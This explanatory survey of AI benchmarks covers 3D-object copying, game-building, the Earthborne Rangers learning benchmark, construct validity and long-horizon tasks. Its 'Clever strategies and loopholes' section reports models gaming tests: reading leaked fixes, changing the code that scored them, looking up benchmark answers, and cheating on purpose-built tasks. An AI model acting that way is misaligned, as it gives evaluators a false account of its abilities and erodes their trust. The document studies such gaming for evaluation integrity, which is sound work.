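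A tester who has the original 3D object can measure how closely a copy matches it, without asking a judge for an opinion. BlenderGym, a 2025 benchmark, used this approach for edits to existing scenes. It didn't test whether a model could build something from nothing, but newer benchmarks do.

Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, took 212 types of object, such as crabs, staircases and bathroom sinks, from a program that generates 3D models. They gave 12 models either a description or four pictures of each object and asked for a Blender script that would build it. One of their measures is the Chamfer distance. The tester samples 8,192 points from the surface of each object, after centring both objects and scaling them to the same size. If P and Q are the two sets of points and K is the number in each, the distance is:

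CD = (1/K) Σ_{p in P} min_{q in Q} |p − q|² + (1/K) Σ_{q in Q} min_{p in P} |q − p|²

The first term is large if the copy lacks a part of the original, because the points on that part have no close match. The second is large if the copy has something extra. A perfect copy scores close to zero. The measure ignores colour and material.

Many scripts didn't run. About 90% of these failures came from mismatches with Blender 5.0, such as commands that had changed since earlier versions. On average, 69% of scripts produced an object at the first attempt. Gao and colleagues then allowed more attempts and sent models the error messages, which raised the figure to 97%.

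Their detailed results suggest that much of the apparent benefit of error messages came from simply having more than one try. Before sending any error message, they let the model try again from scratch. For the nine models with a breakdown, 549 of the 942 rescued scripts (58%) came from this fresh attempt and the other 393 from the attempts with error messages. Some of those 393 might also have succeeded with another fresh attempt.

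Getting a script to run didn't make the object more accurate. When nine models worked in coding harnesses, where they could run and edit their scripts freely, 99.5% of the scripts produced an object. But the average Chamfer distance for the objects produced was 0.071 with or without the harness. Many objects still had disconnected or floating parts.

Letting models look at their own renders also had mixed effects. The revised objects matched written descriptions slightly better, but for four of the five models they matched reference pictures slightly worse. Gao and colleagues examined some of the objects that scored worse and found several that looked better than before. The picture-similarity score depends on overall appearance, so it can miss a correction to the shape of a leg.

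3DCodeBench also has a public website where people vote between pairs of objects. It shows only objects from scripts that ran, so the ratings don't reflect how often each model's scripts fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rating is much higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and implies that Gemini would win about two thirds of votes between them. But only 46% of Gemini's scripts ran at the first attempt, compared with 91% for Opus 4.7. Someone who gets one attempt might well prefer Opus 4.7, even though Gemini's objects are usually better when its scripts run.

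The votes can also be used to test AI judges. Four Google models looked at pictures of 2,508 pairs and agreed with the human voter 63% to 65% of the time, with ties and "both bad" as possible answers. Agreement fell to between 52% and 57% when they read the scripts instead, which suggests that a judge needs to see the object and can't just read the code that makes it. Both results are lower than BlenderWorld's 83%, but they compare the judge with one voter rather than a majority of three, and single voters are less consistent.

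### How much an agent can see of the original

*3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reused 100 of these objects to study how agents look at things. It tested seven models, each in its own developer's harness, with four levels of access to the original: one picture, four pictures, a camera the agent controlled, or full access in Blender, including the ability to take measurements. The prompt forbade agents with full access from copying the original directly.

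The table shows how similar each copy is to the original, as measured by Uni3D, a neural network that compares 3D shapes. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | One picture | Four pictures | Own camera | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.927 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
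| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.679 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than Opus 5 when the models were given one picture, but fell far behind when they could control the camera. Five models made better copies when they could choose their own views than when given four fixed pictures, but Gemini and MiniMax made worse ones. A benchmark that supplied only fixed pictures would not have shown most of this difference.

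Gemini tended to stop looking too early. It viewed the original about five times per object, compared with 18 for Opus 5. In a follow-up with ten objects, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the views that Fable 5 had chosen, and Gemini's score rose from 0.678 to 0.761, the same as its score with four fixed pictures.

MiniMax, by contrast, looked at the original 32 times per object, but many of its views were distant, badly framed or spoiled by poor display settings. Correcting the settings before each view raised its score on the ten objects from 0.372 to 0.615. The sample is small, but the changes are large, and they suggest that much of the weaker models' trouble was in getting a good view of the object rather than working out its shape.

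Opus 5 was more inventive. It changed the camera's settings so that the view cut through the original and revealed parts hidden by its surface.

Gao and colleagues found that coding harnesses don't improve shape, but the agents in that test had only a written description and were told to keep working until the script ran and produced an object. Liu and colleagues' agents could keep comparing their copy with the original, and most of the models were newer. These differences may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Repeated feedback seems to help agents fix whatever it covers, such as code when they get error messages or dimensions when they get measurements.

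A large improvement during a run does not show that the final object is good. With full access, Opus 5 and Fable 5 gained less from revision than some weaker models because their first versions were already good. MiniMax improved the most on most measures but still finished last.

With full access, Opus 5 took an average of 33 minutes and cost $7.92 per object, compared with 13 minutes and $2.04 when it had one picture. A tester who gives an agent one photograph and a short time limit shouldn't expect it to match a demonstration in which the agent could inspect and measure a 3D original.

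The results also add to the doubts about BlenderWorld's use of Claude Code for most models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored nearly the same in 3DHarnessBench, where each used its own developer's harness, but Kimi scored 14 points lower than Qwen in BlenderWorld, where both used Claude Code. The tasks also differed, so the harness may not be the reason, but retesting Kimi on BlenderWorld in its own developer's harness would help show whether it is.

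### Testing a game by playing it

A game can look finished in a screenshot and still be unplayable, because a button does nothing or the player falls through the floor. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can build whole games that work when someone plays them. It has 140 tasks covering 15 types of 2D game, from platformers to visual novels. Agents build each game in Godot, a free game engine that handles graphics, physics and input.

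The agent gets a description of the game, a library of free artwork and up to two hours. One task is to make a dark-fantasy battle game with a title screen, several battlefields, different kinds of soldier, and victory and defeat screens. The agent must also submit one to ten demonstrations of how to play its game, each a list of timed mouse clicks and key presses lasting up to 20 seconds.

The testing software starts a fresh copy of the game for each demonstration, replays the inputs and records the screen. GPT-5.5 then looks at two frames from each second of the recording and scores each requirement in a hidden rubric from 0 to 1. The software uses the highest score from any demonstration for features that need to appear only once, such as a victory screen, and averages the scores for qualities that should last throughout the game, such as readable text.

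The final score is B × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A). B is 1 if the game starts and at least one demonstration is usable, and 0 otherwise. M stands for the rules and controls, D for the amount and variety of content, V for how clearly the screen shows what is happening, and A for art and presentation.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 41.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 39.5%. Opus 4.7 scored 55% for rules and controls but 37% for art and presentation. The agents could often make a game's central activity work, but had more trouble turning it into a complete game with enough to do.

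The 41.5% measures how fully the games met a demanding standard, not how many of them worked. Most games from the stronger agents started and ran, but full marks require something good enough to publish. In the battle game, a working system for moving soldiers earns at most half marks if the soldiers are plain coloured shapes. Someone who only wanted a playable prototype would probably rate these games higher.

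Some low scores also had little to do with the games. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.2%, largely because it often failed to submit usable demonstrations. This is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the model's games were nearly worthless.

Luo and colleagues have a good reason to ask agents for demonstrations. If the tester used another AI to explore each game, a low score might mean the explorer played badly. Fixed inputs give every game's features a fair chance of being seen. But the method also lets the builder choose what the judge sees, as a developer does when editing a launch video. A demonstration can even start the game in a special state, such as a late battle, so a level could earn credit even if no player could reach it from the title screen. Ten demonstrations cover at most 200 seconds of play, and none has to include the unexpected things real players do.

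A tester could reduce this problem by replaying the agent's demonstrations and then having people play each game from the beginning for ten minutes. The replays would show whether the promised features exist, and the play sessions would show whether an ordinary player can find them. The players could also judge whether the game is fun, which GameCraft-Bench isn't designed to measure.

The AI judge is consistent, but there is less evidence that it is accurate. In the cases that Luo and colleagues report, its scores had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point when it marked the same recordings ten times. They also compared its scores with people's for games of three of the 15 types, all made by one model, Kimi K2.6. The judge gave an average of 26.0%, while people gave 22.7%. For idle games, which largely play themselves, the judge's scores were nearly nine points higher than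 people's. This small comparison gives no reason to think that a harsh judge caused the low scores.

Luo and colleagues didn't test Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models would probably score well above 41.5%. The benchmark's gallery of finished games can't provide an updated figure. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that reproduces one of these games, notes that the gallery's selections illustrate what agents have made, and it keeps them separate from the comparison on the full set of tasks.

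## Whether a game measures what it is meant to measure

Even if a judge marks every scene or game correctly, the score can mislead, because the test may measure something other than the ability in its name. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI by dividing a benchmark into the ability of interest, a task that stands in for it, a way of scoring the task, and the claim people make from the score.

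For a game, the argument from the score to the ability has three premises:

1. The game requires the ability, so a player who lacks it can't do well.
2. The score tracks the ability, so a player who has more of it scores higher.
3. Nothing else explains the score, such as memory of the game, luck, or the software around the model.

*Pokémon FireRed* is a weak test of exploration because a model that remembers guides to the game needs to explore less. A harness can also make a model look worse than it is, as ARC Prize found with Astra. Anyone who takes a score as proof that a model has or lacks an ability therefore has to rule out other explanations, such as remembered guides for a high score or the harness for a low one.

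### A board game that few people know

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark that has run into both problems since its launch in July 2026. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether models get better with practice, as a way to study the broader ability to learn on the job.

The benchmark uses a game that rules out some other explanations for a model's results. Few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so poor visual perception matters little, and models that have trouble with the map can use a text tool to find routes. The game requires planning as well as good individual moves. An experienced player needs two to four hours to finish the part the benchmark covers.

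One run consists of ten playthroughs of the first five in-game days. The agent can use the first eight to experiment, and the run's score is the better score from the last two. Each playthrough offers 21 objectives, such as completing missions, and the agent has to find out what they are. It has the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards and a folder for notes. Compaction replaces its history with a summary several times per playthrough, so it has to write down any specific lesson it wants to keep in the notes.

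Much of the skill lies in managing *fatigue*. The player starts with a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) fit a day length of about 24 / (1 + f) rounds, where f is the average fatigue per round, presumably because the player also draws one card each round.

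| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The two models therefore had about half as many rounds as the expert in which to achieve anything.

### Flat scores in July

At launch, Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the game up to 30 times in a row, and their scores stayed flat. All three remained far below the 20 objectives that one experienced person achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

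This makes the plain score a poor measure of learning. A model that scores 12 throughout beats one that improves from 4 to 10, even though only the second has learned anything.

One possible explanation for the flat scores is that the models explored too little. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 broad types of deck, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some used nothing else. In some runs, Gemini also ended several practice games as quickly as it could, to reach the ones that counted. A model that cuts its practice short may have flat scores even if it is able to learn.

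Another possibility is that the models could find the right lessons but not apply them. Epoch AI tested this by giving models a strategy guide with all the advice that an experienced player could think of. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, still well below the expert. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. If a model plays badly even with good advice, excellent notes of its own wouldn't have raised its score much either, so the score is a weak measure of how much it learned.

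The launch report's results supported the claim in its title, which is about one board game. The broader claim in its subtitle, that AI struggles to learn from experience, needed more evidence. Epoch AI acknowledged that a better setup might improve the AI's performance. It had tried code execution and the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex in a few informal experiments, without significant improvement.

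### A score for learning, and a setting that moved it

On 27 July, Epoch AI introduced a more direct measure, the *learning score*:

Learning score = score after eight practice playthroughs − score without them

The second number comes from a fresh run in which the model gets only two playthroughs and is told to score as high as possible immediately. Subtracting it removes most of what the model could already do, including any general skill at card games. The difference slightly understates learning, because a model can use its first playthrough as practice for its second.

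The same update raised the threshold for compaction from 250,000 tokens to about 90% of each model's context window. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported how five models performed at each threshold.

| Model | Score at 250,000 tokens, compared with the higher threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.3 points higher |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.3 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 points higher |
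| Claude Fable 5 | 11.9 points lower |

Each objective is worth about 4.8 points, so GPT-5.5 gained nearly three objectives from a setting unrelated to the game's rules. If a tester moved both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the higher threshold to the lower one, the gap between them would shift by 25 points (more than five objectives) in GPT-5.5's favour, which could easily change which model looks better.

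The setting doesn't explain the flat scores at launch, however, because those tests used 250,000 tokens, the better of the two thresholds for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

For a while, Epoch AI ran every model at both thresholds and reported the better result. This reduced the risk of underrating a model but introduced some selection bias. It now uses 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series, partly to save money. If a future model from another family also does better with the higher threshold, the benchmark might underrate it.

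The July update also changed a run's score from the average of its final playthroughs to the better of the last two. If a model scores 6 objectives in half its games and 10 in the other half, its average is 8, but the better of two games averages 9. The new rule therefore raises its score by one objective without any improvement in play. Models that Epoch AI hasn't re-run keep their old scores, which it warns are not directly comparable with the new ones.

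### How people did

The expert score at launch came from one person's recollection of a recent game. Epoch AI studied human players between 15 July and 15 August. It recruited 15 people from the benchmark makers' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15.

People played under conditions close to the models'. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, had the same information and knew that only their last two playthroughs would count. They could stop before the tenth playthrough, but they had to announce in advance that their next two would be scored, so that they couldn't wait for a good game and then choose to count it.

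Two of the 15 dropped out early, and Epoch AI excluded them. If they quit because they were doing badly, the human average is too high. Suppose the other 13 averaged 12 objectives and the two who left would have managed 3 each. The average for all 15 would then be 10.8.

The group's members also knew the benchmark's makers, directly or through work, and some had played *Earthborne Rangers* before. Their average score is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a typical newcomer would learn. The best score is more useful because it shows what a person can achieve with this interface and this much practice.

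Learning is harder to compare than skill. A person can play a game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measured human learning by subtracting each person's score in the first two playthroughs from their score in the last two. This could exaggerate human learning, because people knew the early games didn't count and might not have tried. Epoch AI read the records of play and found nobody who treated the early games as throwaways, so the exaggeration is probably small.

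### Astra and the banned card

GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model when it came out in September. According to Epoch AI's profile page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. If an attempt means a whole run, with the better of two playthroughs counting, Astra could have got a perfect score on about half its attempts with only a 29% chance of one in each playthrough, since 1 − (1 − 0.29)² is about 0.5.

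Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this "a creative way to break" the benchmark. Earlier models had used the card, but none had used it to full effect. On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and from all the reference material.

The argument for the ban is that the card lets a player get a high score without many of the skills the benchmark is meant to test, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch AI wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick".

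The argument against changing the rules is that Astra followed them. The best player in the human study used the card too. A good learner of this game should find a powerful card and build a strategy around it, and an employer would usually be pleased if a new employee found a legitimate shortcut. Changing the rules after a model has done well can also look like raising the standard because the model met it.

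The perfect scores are strong evidence of learning from experience if Astra discovered the strategy after several disappointing games, and in that case the ban removes that evidence from the main score. They are weak evidence of this if Astra recognised the card's power while reading the card list before its first game. A tester could distinguish these cases by allowing the card and comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. If Astra did just as well with two, it didn't need the practice.

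The ban also affects comparisons. Epoch AI checked several other strong models and found that losing the card made no significant difference to their scores, so it considers older results still roughly comparable. That is reasonable, although five or ten runs per model could be too few to detect a difference of one objective. The comparison with people is a bigger problem, because the human players finished a month before the ban. The best human score came from a game in which the card was available, while a new model has to play without it.

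Epoch AI calls the retroactive change unfortunate and plans to keep testing new models both with and without the card. This is better than choosing one version, because a score with the card shows how well a model can exploit the real game, and a score without it shows whether the model can also handle fatigue and travel. Only the score without the card goes on the leaderboard, so people who look only there will miss the strategy that made Astra's result striking.

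### Gains from practice by October

When the auditors examined the benchmark in July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three, according to Epoch AI. The launch report's title was out of date within about three months. Epoch describes the improvement as modest and attributes it to better note-taking.

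Five objectives out of 21 is a large gain, but learning scores are noisier than ordinary scores because each is the difference between two uncertain averages. If the standard deviation between runs is three objectives, and a tester does five runs with practice and five without, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.9 objectives, and the 95% margin of error is about 4. A gain of five would then be statistically significant, but a gain of two or three might be chance. The gain of five is also the most impressive figure from several models and settings, so a repeat would probably give a somewhat smaller one.

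As models improve, the learning score will have the opposite problem. A model that achieves 19 objectives without practice can gain at most two more, however well it learns. A low learning score could then mean either that the model learns badly or that it was nearly perfect before it practised.

A rise in the ordinary score is less informative about learning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a video game where the player also builds a deck of cards, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Models may therefore do better at *Earthborne Rangers* partly because they have improved at this type of game. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has seen frontier models average above the median human player and occasionally match the best, but that alone doesn't show that they learn as well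 as people do.

### What the auditors recommended

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an independent company that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of EBR-bench. The auditors called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark, though they found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed in August. They were more critical of it as a test of learning, concluding that it may measure learning but "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup prevents models from showing how well they can learn.

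The auditors recommended switching off notes or compaction to see how much each contributes. Epoch AI considers its learning score a response to this, because a run with only two playthroughs involves far fewer notes and summaries. It judged switching them off completely impractical, since models compact several times in a single playthrough. The learning score shows whether practice helped, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the notes from that of the summaries.

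Epoch AI declined most of the other advice:

| Recommendation | Why Epoch declined |
|---|---|
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fall between games | Coping with compaction is also part of that ability |
| Give agents substantially more playthroughs | It tried 18 and found little effect for the extra cost |
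| Use one compaction method for every model | Customers would probably use each developer's own method |

The auditors had seen agents fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and leave contradictions in them. Whether a tester should correct this depends on what "learning" means. To find out the most a model can learn, a tester should give it every reasonable aid, including reminders to tidy its notes. But someone who plans to leave an agent alone with a long job wants to know whether it keeps useful notes without reminders. Epoch AI chose to measure that, and accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't show the upper limit of what models can learn.

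That choice makes failures harder to interpret than successes. An unhelpful setup can hide learning, but it is unlikely to produce a gain of five objectives. The October result is therefore stronger evidence that models can learn from practice than the July result was evidence that they couldn't.

Epoch AI found the recommendation to use a single compaction method compelling but declined it. As with ARC-AGI-3, the dispute is over whether to test every model in one neutral harness or each in its developer's own. If one developer's summaries are much better than another's, part of the difference in learning scores will come from the compaction software.

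Epoch paid for this audit, but there is little sign that the payment softened the findings, since the auditors criticised the benchmark's central claim. In October, Epoch also began publishing reviews of other benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that a later batch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four more lacked enough information for a verdict. Audits can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue that one common type, in which auditors alter a test slightly and see whether the scores change, is fragile.

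### Clever strategies and loopholes

Astra won by using a card that the rules allow. A different problem arises when a model scores highly through a fault in the test, without doing the task the tester intended.

The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in software. A developer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment was apparently misconfigured and contained the later history of each project, including the fixes. The model had read those fixes. Its score attracted a lot of attention in the first few days, before the explanation came out.

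The US standards institute NIST describes similar behaviour in other tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, saw models change the code that scored them. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that models could solve only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

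According to NIST, the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. This is sensible, because a score that comes from reading the answers doesn't measure programming ability in either case. Such solutions also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of tasks honestly, and one of them also finds the answers to half of the rest. That model will score 80%, and the other will look worse because it did what the tester wanted.

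Applied strictly, this standard would also count Astra's strategy as a problem, since the card bypassed what Epoch meant to measure. But it would group the best human player with a model that reads the answers, which seems wrong. A more useful question is whether the method would still work outside the test. Anyone who owns *Earthborne Rangers* can use the card at home, but a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up a solution that hasn't been written yet.

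If a model exploits a loophole, its score is not evidence of the ability being tested, so the tester has to repair the environment and run the test again. A score from a legal strategy still shows how well the model played. The tester can keep that score and make a narrower claim, or change the game and report the new scores separately.

The Gemini agents in Minecraft jumped into the void to reset a stuck dragon, relying on how the software unloads an empty region. The trick is better evidence of their knowledge of the software than of their skill at fighting dragons, but it isn't a fault in the test, because ordinary players can do the same.

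Evaluators often can't tell from the final score which of these has happened. Astra's perfect games and IQuest-Coder's fixes both looked like ordinary successes until people examined how the models had achieved them. A surprisingly high score is therefore a good reason to read the records of the run before announcing a breakthrough.

### How common weak validity is

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers design benchmarks in general. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts then chose and reviewed 445.

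| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability that the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a definition that experts widely accept. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness", for instance, mean different things to different researchers. Bean and colleagues checked for many possible weaknesses, and a single one was enough to count, so finding weaknesses in nearly every paper is a milder criticism than it sounds. They also don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist.

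The exact percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers separately assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The automatic screening may also have dropped some relevant papers. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many company benchmarks and everything built since. Even so, flaws in the method are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for basic statistics.

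Some of the eight recommendations in Bean and colleagues' review apply directly to games: researchers should define the ability precisely, measure any other skills that a task needs, and study the errors that models make. EBR-bench follows these fairly well. Its text tool reduces the effect of models' poor vision, and its figures on fatigue help explain why models fail. It also has a human baseline and repeated runs, which most of the 445 papers in the review lack. Its weakest point is the inference from performance in one board game to the ability to learn on the job.

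A similar inference is uncertain for GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for primary-school mathematics, but find it less clear what the scores show about logical reasoning in general. Exam questions can also be narrow in ways that nobody notices. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that passes may still make mistakes with larger numbers.

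Researchers can also test validity by comparing benchmarks with each other. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and should agree less with tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Tests of a capability such as knowledge or reasoning often agreed as closely with tests of another capability as with tests of the same one. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

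The result for capabilities doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing. The open models among the 53 ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest models tend to be better at almost everything. Knowledge and reasoning could therefore improve together as models get larger, even if they are separate abilities. Comparing models of similar overall strength would be a more demanding test.

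Desai and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one turn, so their results don't cover games, but the same check would suit EBR-bench. *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether AI systems improve with experience in six areas, including software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and strategic games. A benchmark from Doubao (2026), ByteDance's AI brand, has 134 tasks for studying how agents learn from their environments, eight of them games such as *NetHack*. If the models that gain most from practice at *Earthborne Rangers* also gain most on these tests, that would support the claim that EBR-bench measures a general ability to learn. If they don't, its learning score may mostly reflect how well a model takes notes on one card game.

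## What a score on a long task can and cannot show

A *long-horizon task*, such as finishing *Pokémon FireRed* or building a complete game, has hundreds or thousands of dependent steps and lasts hours or days. Over so many steps, even a low error rate adds up to a large chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the agent completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99^100).

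An error does much less harm if the agent notices and repairs it. The chance of success is (1 − e(1 − r))^n, where e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps. The table shows this chance for an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
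| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

In this formula, repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Recovery matters more in practice because no agent can avoid every error in a long task. An agent that is exploring, for instance, has to try paths that turn out to be dead ends. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs 99% of its errors completes a 100-step task 95% of the time, while one that errs on 0.1% of steps but never repairs anything completes it 90% of the time. The Gemini agents in Minecraft died 605 times and still killed the dragon, because they usually lost only time when they died.

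### Errors that come in clusters

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Suppose an agent averages one error per 100-step run and corrects none. If every run contains exactly one error, the agent never finishes. If all the errors fall in one run out of ten, it finishes 90% of the time. Its accuracy per step is 99% in both cases, so how often it will complete the task can't be predicted from that figure alone.

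Whole tasks show the same clustering. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone whose first attempt at a task fails will therefore often fail again at the same task.

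Repairs can also fail for the same reason as the original step. In BlenderWorld, a misreading led Claude Opus 5 to make a sofa's legs too short, and it relied on the same misreading when it checked them.

### Partial credit on long computer tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from July that was revised in October, tested 17 models on 46 tasks. Agents work by typing commands into a computer. One task is to repair a program that detects heatwaves in climate data, another is to answer questions on four legal matters using about 600 documents, and others are games such as chess and *Super Mario Bros*. An average run took 239 rounds of commands and 89 minutes, and cost about $11.

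Each task has several smaller goals. If rₖ is the credit for goal k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight, the task score is R = Σwₖrₖ / Σwₖ. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 28.3% of the tasks, but it got a perfect score on only 19.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 tied for second with 15.2% solved. With one run per task and only 46 tasks, even Grok's lead of 13 points could be due to chance.

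| Model | Tasks solved | Average credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 0.51 | $10.95 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1 | 0.32 | $11.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.27 | $25.77 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0.25 | $9.94 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0.10 | $19.64 |

A count of solved tasks doesn't show the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Neither model solved any tasks, but Kimi came close five times, once scoring 0.94. Across all the models, 63% of runs earned some credit without solving the task.

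Average credit doesn't show whether anyone could use the result. Suppose one agent completes nine of the ten parts of every job, and another completes half its jobs perfectly and fails the rest entirely. The first averages 90% and the second 50%, but only the second ever delivers finished work. As in BlenderWorld, which matters more, average credit or the share of jobs finished, depends on whether a person will complete what the agent leaves undone.

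The credit also depends on the goals the test makers chose. In the chess task, the agent plays an engine far stronger than any human and earns credit for delaying checkmate. That is a sensible way to tell weak players apart, but a rising score doesn't mean the agent is getting close to winning.

### Running out of time and stopping too early

Li and colleagues classified 660 unsuccessful runs and found that 79% ended at the 90-minute limit. Their other totals imply 732 unsuccessful runs, so the breakdown may not cover every model. They conclude that the main difficulty is completing a long task, since agents can often perform many individual steps correctly.

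That is plausible, but the time limit makes it hard to be sure. The limit applies to real time, so a model on a slow service gets fewer steps than one on a fast service. Li and colleagues also set the difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same limit and adjusting the tasks until they were challenging. Many of the runs that hit the limit might have failed even with more time, because their average scores were only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. Repeating some of them with a six-hour limit would show how much of the problem was speed.

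In another 124 runs, the agent chose to stop before solving the task. Li and colleagues call the 14 of these that scored at least 0.75 false finishes. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. All seven may have checked their work badly, but the task may also have a requirement that is unusually easy to miss.

### Scoring by money

A test maker can avoid choosing milestones by giving the agent a business and counting the money at the end. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), published in April, had agents run a simulated start-up for a year. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays salaries that rise with every contract it completes.

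About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The agent has to identify these clients from the pattern of failed contracts. It can see only the last 20 turns of its history, so it also has to write down what it learns.

He and his colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Five made a profit on average, and three of those finished with more than $1 million. Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

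| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies | Notes per 100 turns | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 | $86.07 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | $7.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | $1.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 | $18.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 | $5.03 |

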